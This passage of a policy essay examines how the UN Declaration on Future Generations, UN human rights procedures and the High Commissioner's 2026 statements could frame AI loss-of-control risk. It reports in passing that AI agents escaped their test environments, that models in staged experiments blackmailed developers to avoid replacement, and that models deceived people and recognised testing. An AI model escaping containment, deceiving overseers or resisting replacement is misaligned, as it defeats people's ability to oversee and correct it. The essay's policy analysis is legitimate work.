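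An advocate can find the vocabulary the Declaration lacks in the *Pact for the Future*, to which it is an annex. The Pact opens with a warning of "rising catastrophic and existential risks, many caused by the choices we make". Its other annex, the Global Digital Compact, covers AI governance. National leaders adopted all three texts together, so it is fair to read them together.

However, that reading does not automatically lead to a concern about loss of control. In *Governing AI for the Future of Humanity*, Yusuf, Mueller-Kaler and Lozano-Jaramillo set out to connect the Declaration with the Compact, and propose a network of experts to study possible AI futures and watch for early signs of trouble. The risks they name include algorithmic bias, economic disruption, cybersecurity threats and the use of AI in weapons. Although they are sympathetic readers, they do not single out the danger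 that people might be unable to stop a system.

### From obligations to a pledge

The Dutch and Jamaican ambassadors to the UN led the negotiations, which began in March 2024 with the *Zero Draft of the Declaration on Future Generations*. Revised drafts followed in May (*REV1*), July (*REV2*) and August (*REV3*), and some of the wording changed at almost every stage.

| Subject | Zero draft | REV1 | REV2 | REV3 and final text |
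|---|---|---|---|---|
| What states owe | "our obligations to future generations" | "our obligations", as found in the 1992 Rio Declaration | "our pledge", as found in the Rio Declaration | "our pledge", as found in the Rio Declaration among other places |
| Prosperity | "rights" of future generations to thrive | "ability" to thrive | "opportunity" to thrive | "opportunity" to thrive |
| Health | "rights of future generations" | "the same right" for future generations | "right of future generations" | A right to health, with no mention of future generations as its holders |
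| Technology | "Safe, secure and trustworthy" | "Safe, secure, ethical and trustworthy" | As in REV1, marked as a placeholder | "responsible and ethical use" |
| Special envoy | "Encourage" an appointment, as one option | As in the zero draft | "Request" an appointment, as one option | "Take note of" the proposal |

REV1 kept the word "obligations" but confined it to the Rio Declaration, which is itself non-binding, and REV2 replaced it with the weaker "pledge". No government gave up an existing duty by agreeing to this, because the final preamble separately reaffirms states' "respective obligations under international law". But the new Declaration itself creates no legal duty to future generations.

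A smaller change had a similar effect. In the zero draft, present generations "carry a responsibility towards future generations", but from REV1 onwards they are to "act with responsibility" towards safeguarding their needs and interests. This replaces something owed to future generations with something closer to a description of good behaviour.

The negotiators removed the rights of future generations more gradually. The zero draft assigned rights to future generations in three places, and REV1 removed two of those references. The third, to the right to health, remained until REV3, which changed the aim to well-being "for present and future generations" and no longer named future people as holders of the right. The phrase "needs and interests" had appeared beside the rights in the zero draft, and the negotiators kept it when they deleted the rights.

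Two sources explain some of the changes, though neither explains all of them. IISD (2024), a research institute that reports on UN negotiations, summarised a note by the two ambassadors on how they had produced REV1. They had adjusted the text to language common in the UN system, looked for clear consensus, and left out new proposals that duplicated talks on the Pact or the Compact. This fits the removal of "rights", since UN texts had used "needs and interests" for decades, but it does not explain "pledge", which appeared a month later.

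The other explanation is political. According to *Back to the Future*, a legal commentary on the summit, some authoritarian governments wanted the talks to focus on sustainable development instead of human rights. The Group of 77, a coalition of 134 developing countries, supported them. Several Western governments, particularly in the European Union, pushed for more human rights language. The commentary does not name the governments that objected to particular phrases, so advocates should be cautious about blaming any one government for the loss of future generations' rights.

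It also credits REV3 with stronger language on safety, but REV3 weakened the safety language on technology by dropping the words "safe, secure".

In August the ambassadors put REV3 under a silence procedure, in which a text passes unless somebody objects by a deadline. IISD's *Silence Broken on Summit of the Future Outcomes, Talks Continue* reports that delegations objected to 20 paragraphs. *Broken Silence* (Surasky, 2024) lists the United Kingdom, the United States, Russia and several developing countries among the objectors. Surasky wrote in a later post that by 9 September two delegations still objected to four paragraphs, which dealt with families and solidarity between generations, peace and security, historical inequality, and migration.

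Anyone who hopes to name AI next time can learn from the peace paragraph. REV3 introduced a reference to "a safer world without nuclear weapons", and the September revision strengthened it to "the goal of a world free of nuclear weapons". The final text omits nuclear weapons altogether. The ambassadors had warned that this paragraph depended on the parallel talks over the Pact, which may fully explain the omission. Still, the removed reference was the only one in any of these drafts to a technology that could kill millions of people.

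### The missing words on existential risk

Hale and colleagues made existential risk one of their four themes and singled out AI systems "not aligned with human values" as a concern. They wanted the Declaration to cover even improbable dangers, for the same reason people wear seat belts on trips that will almost certainly end safely.

Their other reason was that risks which look negligible over one government's term can become unacceptable over several lifetimes. Suppose some disaster has a 0.1 per cent chance of happening each year. The chance over a four-year term is about 0.4 per cent, but over a century it is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 9.5 per cent. A politician who cares only about the next election might ignore a risk that someone who cares about great-grandchildren could not. This reasoning suits pandemics, which recur, better than it suits AI, because many of those who fear a loss of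 control expect the danger to be concentrated in the years when companies first build very capable systems. If so, the government in office at that time would face most of the risk.

In his 2023 brief, Guterres suggested similar wording, in which states would recognise "an era of existential threats", accept "a duty to protect future generations from foreseeable harms", and commit themselves to "the continued existence of humanity". He reported that some states had asked for a declaration to help identify, manage and monitor global existential risks.

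None of this reached the negotiating drafts. The United Nations' *Issues Paper on the Intergovernmental Process for the Declaration on Future Generations*, which summarizes the 2023 discussions, mentions "survival" only in connection with the environment, and its paragraph on preparedness refers to "various future global shocks". The zero draft and all three revisions do not mention existential risk, so the phrase had been dropped before line-by-line negotiation began.

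Supporters reacted in different ways. Peace Child International's *Commentary on the Zero Draft* complained that most of the commitments had "little, if anything, to do with the existential threats" facing future generations, and compared them to motherhood and apple pie. The School of International Futures' *Long-term governance* still listed existential risks among the Declaration's key considerations, although the drafts did not mention them. The final text contains no precautionary principle, although a submission in the United Nations' *Compilation of Stakeholders’ written inputs for the Declaration on Future Generations* had asked for precaution over policies and technologies that might harm future people.

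The wish to avoid duplication may have played a part. The Pact's own zero draft, dated January 2024, already referred to "potentially catastrophic and existential risks", and a diplomat could reasonably have thought that one mention was enough. But the ambassadors announced their rule against duplication when they issued REV1 and applied it to new proposals, and they did not offer it as a reason for what the zero draft left out.

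If an advocate claims that "associated risks" in the technology commitment includes human extinction, a government lawyer can reply that people proposed such wording in 2023 and states did not adopt it. The advocate's best answer is that the same leaders endorsed the phrase in the Pact on the same day.

### The envoy and the 2028 review

The Declaration has two follow-up mechanisms, and neither was operating in late 2026.

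Guterres proposed a Special Envoy for Future Generations, who would advise and advocate but have no operational role. Governments only took note of the idea. Tilbury (2026), in *Future Generations in Global Governance*, reports that in October 2024 a senior UN official, Guy Ryder, said Guterres would make the appointment "in the coming weeks". Tilbury also reports that in June 2025 the member states' budget committee declined to pay for the post, and that the proposed UN budget for 2026 did not include it. The UN's tracking page, *Paragraph 32(a)*, records that officials finished the job description and budget proposal by July 2025, but that the appointment is "temporarily on hold" because of the UN's finances and its UN80 reform programme. Tilbury found no change by August 2026. Guterres leaves office at the end of December, so the decision will probably fall to his successor.

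The other is a high-level meeting of the General Assembly to review how governments have carried out the Declaration. The Declaration schedules it for the Assembly's eighty-third session, which opens in September 2028, and Tilbury expects it at the start of that session. The Secretary-General must present a report beforehand. Guterres had wanted a permanent commission on future generations, but governments agreed only to a single meeting. He had warned that anything less than a standing forum risked strong rhetoric with no practical means of implementation.

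Four years is a normal gap between declaration and review at the UN, but it is a very long time in AI development. The agents reached Hugging Face's servers in July 2026, less than halfway through that period.

Tilbury describes a Group of Friends of Future Generations, which Jamaica and the Netherlands convened to press other governments for action. Tilbury also describes a planned network of officials responsible for the subject across UN agencies. In March 2026 the European Commission adopted a Strategy on Intergenerational Fairness, with a progress report due in early 2028 to coincide with the UN review. Someone who wants loss of control on the agenda has two realistic targets, the Group of Friends and the Secretary-General's report. Whoever drafts that report has yet to decide which risks to technology governance deserve a paragraph.

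### Two texts with stronger wording

Advocates who find the Declaration too weak can cite two other texts, though neither binds states. One grants future generations rights, and the other, which is older, addresses the survival of humanity.

A group of experts adopted the *Maastricht Principles on the Human Rights of Future Generations* in February 2023, after six years of research and consultation. The experts recognised future generations as holders of internationally recognised human rights, according to Eco-Business' *The United Nations wants to appoint a special envoy for future generations*. A central part of their reasoning is that no human rights treaty limits its protection to people alive now. Surya Deva, the UN Special Rapporteur on the right to development, has recommended speaking of future generations' rights rather than their needs or interests. *Back to the Future* reports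 that he would extend the term "future generations" to all organisms that will live on Earth.

A lawyer can cite the Principles as a serious interpretation of existing law, as they would a scholarly book. But governments did not negotiate them. When governments negotiated on the same subject a year later, their first draft contained rights, but the final text did not. An advocate who quotes the Principles to a foreign ministry should expect the ministry to raise this.

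UNESCO's 1997 *Declaration on the Responsibilities of the Present Generations Towards Future Generations* has more authority because UNESCO's member states adopted it. Its language is also closer to catastrophic AI risk than anything in the 2024 text. Hale and colleagues quote its preamble, which states that "the very existence of humankind and its environment are threatened". Article 3 says that present generations "should strive to ensure the maintenance and perpetuation of humankind". Article 6 adds that advances in science and technology should not endanger "the preservation of the human and other species".

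Article 6's heading refers to the human genome and biodiversity, and its drafters were thinking mainly of biology, though its wording seems to fit AI well. The verbs "should strive" and "should not" express an aspiration. Like the 2024 Declaration, the UNESCO text protects "needs and interests". Its narrow advantage is that in Article 3, states described the continuation of humanity as worth working for in itself, without having to say who would suffer if it stopped.

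### Rights for people who do not exist

One philosophical reason to prefer "needs and interests" to "rights" is that a right normally belongs to somebody who can hold it, and the people who will be born in 2090 don't exist in 2026. On this view, they have rights only in a figurative sense.

The usual reply is that an act can violate a right that comes into existence only after the act. Suppose an engineer approves a school with a faulty roof, and twenty years later the roof falls on a ten-year-old. It would be odd to conclude that the engineer could not have violated the child's right to life because the child did not exist at the time of the approval. The philosopher Joel Feinberg defended a similar view in *The Rights of Animals and Unborn Generations* (1974). He argued that future people will certainly have interests once they exist, and that the living can protect or damage those interests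 now.

I find nothing in this reply that depends on a particular technology, and an AI system could stand in for the roof.

A country that let companies build unsafe automated controls into its power stations could violate the rights of people born later in this way.

Legal scholars still disagree about whether the law should recognise future generations' rights. *Back to the Future* cites Wewerinke-Singh, Garg and Agarwalla as supporters, and Humphreys as an opponent who wants the law to focus on people alive now. The commentary presents the loss of these rights from the Declaration as regrettable, but acknowledges that the result matches current international law, in which references to future generations are mostly in preambles or aspirational clauses.

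An advocate can often avoid the dispute, because a duty does not always need a matching right. For example, a trustee can have a duty to manage money for grandchildren not yet born. The International Court of Justice has used the related idea of intergenerational equity in climate law, though as a guide to interpreting other rules.

### The non-identity problem

Derek Parfit raised a harder problem in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). Which people are born depends on exactly when their parents conceive. A large change in policy alters where people work, whom they meet and when they have children, so after a century or two the population will be entirely different from the one that would otherwise have existed. Parfit called the resulting puzzle the non-identity problem.

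One of his examples applies easily to AI. A community chooses a cheap energy policy that involves burying nuclear waste, and life is somewhat better for the next hundred years. Centuries later, an earthquake releases radiation and kills thousands of people. The choice seems clearly wrong, but if the community had chosen the safer policy, those victims would never have existed. If their lives were worth living, the policy did not make them worse off.

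Now suppose a government allows companies to run the economy on AI systems that nobody can fully control. The economy grows rapidly, but in 2150 the systems fail and kill millions of people who would never have been born without that economy. If wronging people means making them worse off, it is unclear whom the government wronged.

Parfit thought that such choices were wrong, but that people had misidentified why. He argued that if the same number of people would live under either policy, it is worse if those who live are worse off than those who would otherwise have lived. This principle compares outcomes, so no particular person needs to have a complaint. It settles the 2150 case, provided that the numbers are similar. Parfit also looked for a satisfactory principle for cases where the numbers differ, but admitted that he had failed to find one.

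Others keep the individual complaint but drop the requirement that the victim be worse off overall. Suppose a woman's parents met as refugees during a war, and she later loses a leg to a mine left over from it. She would not exist without the war, but she can still complain about the mine because she has a claim not to be maimed, however she came to be born. A victim in 2150 could make the same complaint about a missing shutdown mechanism. Critics answer that this claim is hard to reconcile with the fact that the victim is glad to be alive and could not have existed under other circumstances.

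The lawyer Edith Brown Weiss avoided this problem in another way, by assigning rights to generations as groups. Those rights don't depend on which individuals belong to the generation of 2150.

The Declaration's phrase "needs and interests" handles these difficulties fairly well. People alive in 2150 will need food, health and institutions they can influence, and a government can plan for those needs without knowing who those people will be. The phrase is weaker in law than "rights", but it is easier to defend philosophically.

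### Extinction

All these replies to the non-identity problem assume that future people will exist. After extinction there would be none, so the Declaration's definition of future generations as those "who will inherit this planet" would cover nobody.

Feinberg accepted this consequence. He concluded that if everyone voluntarily stopped having children, the end of the species would be a tragedy but would violate nobody's rights, because merely possible people have no right to be born. An AI catastrophe would differ because it would kill billions of people without their consent, violating their rights. By Feinberg's reasoning, it would still not violate the rights of people who were never born as a result.

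The slogan that a generation gambling with the human future wrongs those who come after it does not work for extinction, so an advocate needs different grounds there. If the gamble ends in extinction, nobody comes after. If it pays off, the people who come after have lost nothing and may be richer for it. They could call their ancestors reckless, as a passenger might call a drunk driver reckless after getting home safely, but the passenger was exposed to the danger, while they did not yet exist. The slogan does work for a catastrophe that leaves survivors, or for a permanent loss of control in which people go on living with no power over their own affairs.

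Parfit asked readers to compare peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 per cent of humanity, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He believed most people would see the greater difference between peace and the first war. He thought the difference between the two wars was very much greater, because only the second would cut off everything humanity might have become. Hale and colleagues reason similarly when they write that governments must not take the existence of future generations for granted. They weaken the point when they refer to future generations' "own right to life", because that appeals to victims who would never exist.

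The objection to Parfit's position is that it seems to make creating more people a goal for governments. That would have consequences for reproductive rights and for the standing of longtermism, the view that protecting the far future is a key moral priority. A state can want humanity to continue without wanting the largest possible population, but advocates may have to explain this every time they make the argument.

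Samuel Scheffler argued in *Death and the Afterlife* (2013) that human extinction would be a loss to people alive today because it would undermine things they value. Much of what people do, such as researching a disease or looking after a forest, makes sense to them because they expect others to carry on after they die. If they learned that humanity would end shortly after their own deaths, many of these activities would lose their point. This reply doesn't depend on harm to unborn people or on any view about population size. It also makes the future-generations argument partly an argument about the present generation, which some advocates will see as a retreat.

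For most policy purposes, the possible deaths of people alive today are reason enough to act. Hale and colleagues call current efforts against very large risks "imprudently small" even when they count only people alive today. Future generations matter to the argument mainly when a government accepts a small chance of extinction in return for large benefits now and must decide how much weight to give the future it is putting at risk.

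### Two draft paragraphs

Suppose that a campaign group is preparing a submission for the 2028 review. The Declaration supports a paragraph like this:

> In the Declaration on Future Generations, governments pledged to mitigate the risks of new and emerging technologies through effective governance at all levels. They also recognised that inaction can affect later generations. The Pact for the Future, adopted with it, warns of catastrophic and existential risks. In 2026, AI agents escaped the environments meant to contain them and entered outside computer systems. We ask member states to treat loss of control over more capable systems as one of the risks they pledged to mitigate, to include it in their risk analyses, and to report to this review on what they have done.

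Each sentence about the UN texts is supported by a passage in them. The group correctly attributes the existential-risk wording to the Pact. It presents the link to loss of control as a request, so a hostile delegate cannot accuse the group of misquoting. The request to report also suits the meeting, where governments are to give updates on what they have done. The paragraph's weakness is that a government could agree with all of it and do very little. A delegate from a developing country might also ask what the group proposes on technology transfer, and the group would need an answer.

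The following version is more stirring and would not survive the first reply:

> The Declaration on Future Generations legally obliges states to protect the right of future generations to exist. It recognises advanced AI as an existential risk and requires governments to prohibit any system that humans might be unable to control. A government that permits such systems violates the rights of billions of unborn people and must answer to the Special Envoy for Future Generations.

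The Declaration is not binding. Negotiators removed both "obligations to future generations" and future generations' rights from it, and no draft included a right to exist. The text mentions neither AI nor existential risk, and a pledge to mitigate risks through governance lets each government choose something milder than a prohibition. Feinberg's problem applies to the billions of unborn people, because they will not be born if the feared extinction happens. There is no envoy, and an envoy with an advisory role could not hold a government to account.

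A group that wants to mention extinction could add one sentence to the supported version: "In 1997, UNESCO's member states declared that present generations should strive to ensure the perpetuation of humankind." This is accurate and does not depend on anyone's right to be born. If the group also wants to claim a legal duty, it will have to cite the ICCPR and argue from the lives of people who already exist.

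## What UN human rights bodies can do with the claim, and have done

UN human rights bodies can ask questions, publish findings and make recommendations, but they cannot order a government to regulate AI. A government may still respond because it dislikes the criticism or because its own courts, press or parliament take up the point. The procedures differ in who can start them and which countries they reach. Reach matters because the United States and China host most of the leading frontier developers.

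| Procedure | Who can start it | What comes out | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human Rights Council resolution | Any UN member state can propose one, but only the 47 Council members vote | A recommendation, sometimes with a request for a report or a new expert post | Has stayed away from the Council since February 2025 | Council member until the end of 2026 |
| Letter from an independent expert | Anyone with credible information can ask for one | A public letter to a government or company, with any reply | Within reach | Within reach |
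| Universal Periodic Review | Automatic, about every five years | Recommendations from other states, which the government accepts or declines | Did not attend its review in November 2025 | Took part in January 2024 |
| Human Rights Committee general comment | The Committee | An interpretation of the ICCPR | Party to the ICCPR | Not a party |
| Human Rights Committee country review | The Committee, on a fixed timetable | Criticisms and recommendations | Within reach | Hong Kong and Macao only |
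| Individual complaint to the Committee | A victim who has already tried the national courts | A finding on whether the state broke the ICCPR | Not available | Not available |
| Statement by the High Commissioner | The High Commissioner | A speech, letter or report | Within reach | Within reach |

None of these results is legally binding in itself, but those from the Human Rights Committee carry the most legal weight because they concern duties that states accepted when they joined the ICCPR.

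### Council resolutions

Only governments can propose a resolution. Usually a handful of states write a draft, negotiate over it in Geneva and then put it to the Council. Campaign groups with UN accreditation can submit written statements, speak in debates and lobby the states writing the draft.

Frontier AI would fit into the UN Human Rights Council's regular resolution on human rights and new and emerging digital technologies. A group of states led by South Korea drafts it. The Geneva Internet Platform, which tracks digital policy at the UN, lists versions from 2019 and 2021. Another followed in 2023, and the Council adopted *New and emerging digital technologies and human rights* (2025) without a vote that July. If the two-year cycle holds, the next version is due in mid-2027.

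The Council adopts a text without a vote when no member objects strongly enough to ask for one, so drafters soften the wording to avoid a vote. The 2023 United Nations text is typical, with a preamble "encouraging" states and technology companies to implement the Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights. The sponsors could insist on stronger wording and win a majority vote, but they might then lose the cooperation of the countries where the developers are.

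A resolution can achieve more if it creates a post. In June 2013, Edward Snowden revealed the scale of American electronic surveillance. Brazil and Germany took up the issue at the UN, and in March 2015 the Council created the post of Special Rapporteur on the right to privacy. The precedent is encouraging for AI safety advocates because the process took less than two years and began with the conduct of a powerful state. But Snowden had documents showing what the United States was already doing. A new expert on AI would also need staff, and the UN has not found the money for its envoy for future generations.

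### Independent experts

The Council appoints experts, called special procedures, to study a country or a subject. Most are individual Special Rapporteurs, and a few subjects have a working group of five. They are unpaid and take no instructions from governments.

Anyone can send an allegation to the UN's human rights experts, without going to court first and regardless of which treaties the country has ratified. If the experts find the allegation credible, they can write to the government, normally giving it sixty days to answer, and they later publish the letter and any reply. They can also write to companies. The Special Rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, whose work covers the right to life, could therefore ask OpenAI how its agents got out of their test environments in July 2026, and ask the US government what it had done to investigate. Neither would have to answer, but the published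 record would show if they did not.

So far the UN's experts have mostly looked at aspects of AI other than catastrophic risk. The UN Working Group on Business and Human Rights (2025) examined governments and companies that buy and use AI but do not develop it, so it left out developers' decisions, which matter most for loss of control. In June 2026 Irene Khan, the Special Rapporteur on freedom of expression, presented a report on AI to the Human Rights Council. *Freedom of Expression in the Digital Sphere* (Dolgoff, 2026) reports that the discussion focused on expression and access to information. This is to be expected, because each expert considers AI within a specific mandate.

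The experts' use of "red lines" can also mislead. In a statement carried by ReliefWeb, a UN humanitarian news service, the Working Group asked states to set "clear red lines" on AI, giving as examples real-time remote facial recognition, mass surveillance and predictive policing. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* also covers engineered pandemics and the loss of human control. A diplomat could endorse "red lines on AI" in the Working Group's sense without accepting any limit on how capable or autonomous a system may become.

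### The Universal Periodic Review

In the Universal Periodic Review, governments question one another. Each UN member state comes up for review about every five years, in a session of three and a half hours. Campaign groups can submit up to 2,815 words, or twice that if several groups write together, and the UN human rights office condenses all the submissions into a short summary. Other governments make the recommendations, so a group that wants one on AI has to persuade a friendly embassy to put it forward.

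The state under review then "supports" each recommendation or "notes" it, which is a polite way of declining. Supporting a recommendation makes it a public promise that other governments can ask about at the next review.

This procedure applies to China even though China has not ratified the ICCPR, because it covers human rights generally and not only the treaties a country has joined. But China's next review will not come until 2028 or 2029. The United States did not attend its review in November 2025, and the Council postponed the session. Only Israel had missed its review before, in 2013.

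The review timetable is poorly suited to the speed of AI development. China was last reviewed two and a half years before the breach at Hugging Face, when hardly any government would have thought to raise the possibility of such a breach.

### The Human Rights Committee

The Committee could write a general comment on AI, or a shorter statement applying General Comment 36, on the right to life, to AI. It invites comments on its drafts from states, campaign groups and scholars, but does not need governments to agree with the result. General Comment 36 took about three years. Advocates could get a more modest result sooner by asking the Committee to examine, in a country review, whether the state supervises its AI developers as closely as its hospitals and security firms.

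In these reviews a government reports on how it has carried out the ICCPR, campaign groups send in their own accounts, and Committee members question officials in public. The Committee then publishes its concerns and recommendations. The United States last appeared in October 2023, and its next review is due around 2031.

Individual complaints are closer to a court case, but the Committee can hear them only against states that have joined a separate protocol. Canada, France and South Korea, which all have AI developers, have joined. The United States, China and the United Kingdom, where Google DeepMind has its headquarters, have not. While it considers a complaint, the Committee can also ask the state to hold off on an action that would cause irreparable harm. It has done this mostly for people facing deportation or execution. In theory it could ask a government to delay the release of an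 AI model, but the person complaining would first have to show that the danger affects them personally.

When the United States ratified the ICCPR in 1992, it accepted a little-known procedure that lets other states complain to the Committee that it is failing to meet its obligations, provided they have accepted the procedure too. Germany and the United Kingdom are among those that have. The Committee would try to broker a settlement and then write a report, but it would not give a ruling. No state appears ever to have used the procedure. A government would have to be very frightened, or already on terrible terms with Washington, to formally accuse the United States of endangering its citizens through AI.

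### The United States and China

Of the two main host states, the United States has ratified the ICCPR but not the Convention on the Rights of the Child, while China has ratified the Convention but not the ICCPR. Within China, the ICCPR applies only in Hong Kong and Macao, because it already applied there before they returned to Chinese rule.

Article 6 of the children's convention recognises every child's inherent right to life and requires states to ensure the child's survival "to the maximum extent possible". China ratified the convention in 1992 with a reservation to that article, but the reservation concerns family planning and has no bearing on AI. An advocate could therefore ask the Committee on the Rights of the Child to question Chinese officials about dangerous AI systems. Any safety rule that followed would protect adults as well as children.

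No UN human rights treaty with a right to life binds both countries. Advocates would have to make the case to two committees in different years, and each government could point out that the other was not answering to the same body.

The United States finished its term on the Council in December 2024 and announced in early February 2025 that it would no longer take part. China's second consecutive term ends at the end of 2026, and the Council's rules then require it to stand down for at least a year. Neither country is therefore likely to have a vote when the digital technologies resolution comes up in 2027. Their absence may make a strong text easier to pass, but also easier for both countries to ignore. China can still lobby as an observer, and surely will.

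### Volker Türk's earlier warnings

The High Commissioner needs no sponsor, vote or ratification to speak about AI. Türk began doing so soon after he took office, but for more than three years he mostly talked about dangers of AI other than catastrophe.

In February 2023 he called recent advances in AI a grave threat to human rights, according to The Star's *UN says AI poses 'serious risk' for human rights* (2023). In July 2025 he told UN News (2025) that there was "a window of opportunity" to shape the rules for digital technology. That November he warned that generative AI can "manipulate, distort and distract" when people exploit it for political or economic gain (UN News, 2025).

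His interview at the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026 is the clearest comparison with what came later. According to UN News's (2026) summary, he saw inequity, bias and discrimination as the biggest human rights risk from the rapid expansion of AI. He also said that developers could create a "Frankenstein's monster", but he attributed this to their poor understanding of social and ethical principles, and an engineer who understood these principles well could still lose control of a system.

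The High Commissioner's office published its main legal work on the subject, a report on human rights due diligence, on 18 June 2026 (University of Padova Human Rights Centre, *United Nations High Commissioner for Human Rights*, 2026). Due diligence here means the continuing process of identifying, preventing and accounting for risks to people's rights. According to a summary by CADE, a civil society project on digital policy, the report says that states must regulate private companies all along the AI supply chain, including developers (*OHCHR calls for continuous human rights checks across AI lifecycle*). It also says that states should require human rights impact assessments, independent audits and monitoring of systems in use, and that regulators should have powers to investigate and enforce the rules in higher-risk contexts.

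An AI safety advocate could use nearly all of this. Tests before release, outside auditors and a regulator with real powers are standard proposals for reducing catastrophic risk. The report even invokes the precautionary principle, which Druzin and colleagues need to extend beyond the environment. It adds that states should not deploy certain systems, or should prohibit particular uses, if they cannot effectively reduce the risks.

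But the office had other harms in mind when it linked the precautionary principle to policing, borders, migration, welfare and military uses. CADE's *UN rights office calls for stronger human rights checks on AI systems* lists the dangers as discrimination, unlawful surveillance, privacy violations, automated denial of public services, biased decisions and harms from military or security uses. Most of these involve a government using AI on people. An audit designed to catch them would look for biased outcomes or missing appeal procedures, and might not test whether a model can escape from its developer's servers.

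### The Global Dialogue in Geneva

A few weeks later, governments met in Geneva for the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The General Assembly had created the Dialogue in August 2025, together with a scientific panel on AI. The Assembly's agenda listed safe, secure and trustworthy AI as one topic and human rights as another. A government could therefore send its safety specialists to one discussion and its human rights diplomats to the other, although a right-to-life argument is supposed to bring the two groups together.

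UNRIC's *From AI to ‘killer robots’* reports that Yoshua Bengio, the AI scientist who co-chairs the panel, raised the danger of losing control of AI. He warned that frontier models had proved able to deceive people and to recognise when they were being tested, and he saw no sign that development would slow down.

Some human rights organisations were already thinking about frontier developers. In its *Submission to the United Nations Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, the Institute for Human Rights and Business asked for risk disclosure before release, independent auditing and structured attempts to make models misbehave, and wanted these safeguards to be "binding on companies, not merely encouraged". The Council had used the word "encouraged" in 2023. The Dialogue could not grant the request because the Assembly had designed it to end in a summary by its co-chairs, not a negotiated agreement.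 A second Dialogue will take place in New York in May 2027.

### The speech of 7 September

Türk opened the Council's autumn session with a survey of human rights around the world. He spoke mostly about subjects other than AI, including wars, climate change, inequality and racism. Global Issues' *AI* (2026) reported that he joined calls to ban weapons that can kill without human involvement.

Türk's passage on AI went well beyond anything in his New Delhi interview. Raja (2026), in *UN*, reported that he sided with "industry insiders" who fear that advanced AI might threaten humanity's existence. He called a system "too powerful" if it escapes its testing environment or blackmails its developers to avoid being switched off. The escape had happened that summer, but the blackmail came from staged experiments in which Anthropic put models in a fictional company and gave them a reason to resist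 replacement.

He asked countries that host AI, or belong to its supply chain, to agree on red lines as a minimum. He also wanted independent verification and closer cooperation on security among companies, and promised to write to them within days. Including the supply chain was shrewd because it brings in countries such as the Netherlands, South Korea and Japan, which make chips or the machines that produce them and are much more comfortable with the UN human rights system than the US or Chinese governments are.

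Türk attributed the warning about existential risk to people in the industry. He did not present it as a conclusion his office had reached by interpreting the right to life, and the office's report eleven weeks earlier had concentrated on other harms. The speech is therefore good evidence that a senior human rights official will repeat the warning in his own forum, but weak evidence that human rights law persuaded him of it.

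Türk's office described the risks in milder terms than the speech had. Michael West Media's *AI could pose existential risk to humanity* (2026) reported that they included disruptions to services, communications and democratic systems. Those could be very serious, and a long failure of essential services could kill many people. But few of the insiders whose concerns Türk said he shared would call a disruption "existential".

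### The letter of 14 September

A week later Türk published an open letter to states and frontier developers. He had announced it before that week's public alarm. On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned, warning that the people building AI believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. On 12 September Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, published an essay arguing that developers should slow down enough for safety measures to keep pace. The letter appeared two days later and read partly as a reply.

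Global Issues' *Countries must increase AI regulation to avoid ‘existential risks’* (2026), a UN News report, gives Türk's main demands. He wants governments that host frontier developers to make them report serious incidents and carry out human rights due diligence, and to verify what their systems can do. He called voluntary self-regulation "nowhere near sufficient" and wrote that the few host states had "a particular obligation" to hold these companies to account. He also wants the United States and China to align their approaches to avoid a race to the bottom.

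According to Europa Press' *La ONU insta a Estados y empresas a gobernar la IA* (2026), he also described limits on recursive self-improvement as an important step. In that process, an AI system repeatedly redesigns itself to become more capable. The proposal comes from the debate about loss of control, and due diligence on welfare algorithms would not have led to it. Its appearance in a letter from the High Commissioner is probably the best result the reframing has had so far.

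Türk wrote that all human rights were at risk, and la diaria's *ONU alerta que la carrera por la IA pone en riesgo los* (2026) reported that he named the rights to life, food, privacy, health and security. He said that the risks were not hypothetical. This is plainly true of privacy and discrimination, where AI has already done harm, but not in the same sense of mass deaths after a loss of control. Readers could assume the second kind of risk is as certain as the first, though a government lawyer would quickly separate them.

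Türk also used "existential" loosely. The New Indian Express' *UN calls for 'urgent action' to rein in AI* (2026) quotes him on "greater existential risks to every aspect of our lives". That could mean almost anything, so although the statement is easy to agree with, it is hard to base a policy on.

The letter also warned of irreversible change affecting "generations of humanity to come". But its most memorable line about fairness concerned "the generation now entering adulthood", who will live with decisions they have had no say in. Those young people fall outside the definition of future generations in the Declaration on Future Generations, but they are arguably the better example for AI because they can already complain for themselves.

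### What happened next

Leaders at OpenAI, Google and xAI endorsed Amodei's proposal, including its call for outside evaluation of models, before Türk's letter came out, so their apparent agreement with Türk was not a response to him. Türk welcomed the proposal and added that governments had to act as well.

No host government or frontier developer seems to have adopted any of Türk's requests because of the letter. The United States was the least likely to. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, had told the UN Security Council in September 2025 that his country rejected attempts by international bodies to assert centralised control over AI. The United States had also opposed Türk's second term, as had Russia. Türk used the same speech to warn about AI and to demand accountability for deaths in American immigration custody. Demanding that accountability was his job, but it meant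 that American officials who might have listened on AI heard the request from someone who was publicly criticising their government on another subject.

Governments and accredited groups comment on a High Commissioner's survey in a debate, but the Council does not vote on it, so it did not have to decide anything. Some headlines obscured the difference between the High Commissioner's view and a decision by the UN. Europa Press and la diaria both attributed the letter to "the UN", and Michael West Media wrongly called Türk "UN chief". An advocate can accurately write that the High Commissioner has warned of existential risk. The 47 governments on the Council have not endorsed that warning in a resolution, and the Human Rights Committee has not endorsed it either.

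In September, The Next Web's *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI* (2026) presented Türk's request alongside the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*. Governments had not agreed on any red lines by then, and in early December they seemed unlikely to do so by the petition's end-of-year deadline. On 19 November, according to Euronews' *BM insan hakları şefi Türk* (2026), Türk complained that AI was being run in an almost medieval way and described it as an ancient story about power in futuristic dress. He was returning to the theme he had pursued before September, the concentration of power in a few companies.

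### Incident reporting in three procedures

Türk's most practical request was for host states to require companies to report serious incidents. It is specific enough to show how each procedure might handle it. The three drafts below are invented, but they follow the usual practice of the bodies concerned.

In a Council resolution that has to pass without a vote, the request might become:

> Encourages States and business enterprises, including technology companies, to share information, as appropriate, on incidents involving new and emerging digital technologies that have an adverse impact on human rights.

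Nobody has to report anything under this wording. It now refers to businesses in general instead of frontier developers, there is no authority to receive the reports, and "as appropriate" lets whoever has the information decide whether to share it. The sponsors might still consider it a success, because the Council would at least have mentioned incidents and could strengthen the wording two years later.

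In the Universal Periodic Review, a friendly government might say:

> Consider introducing a legal requirement for developers of advanced AI to report serious incidents to an independent authority.

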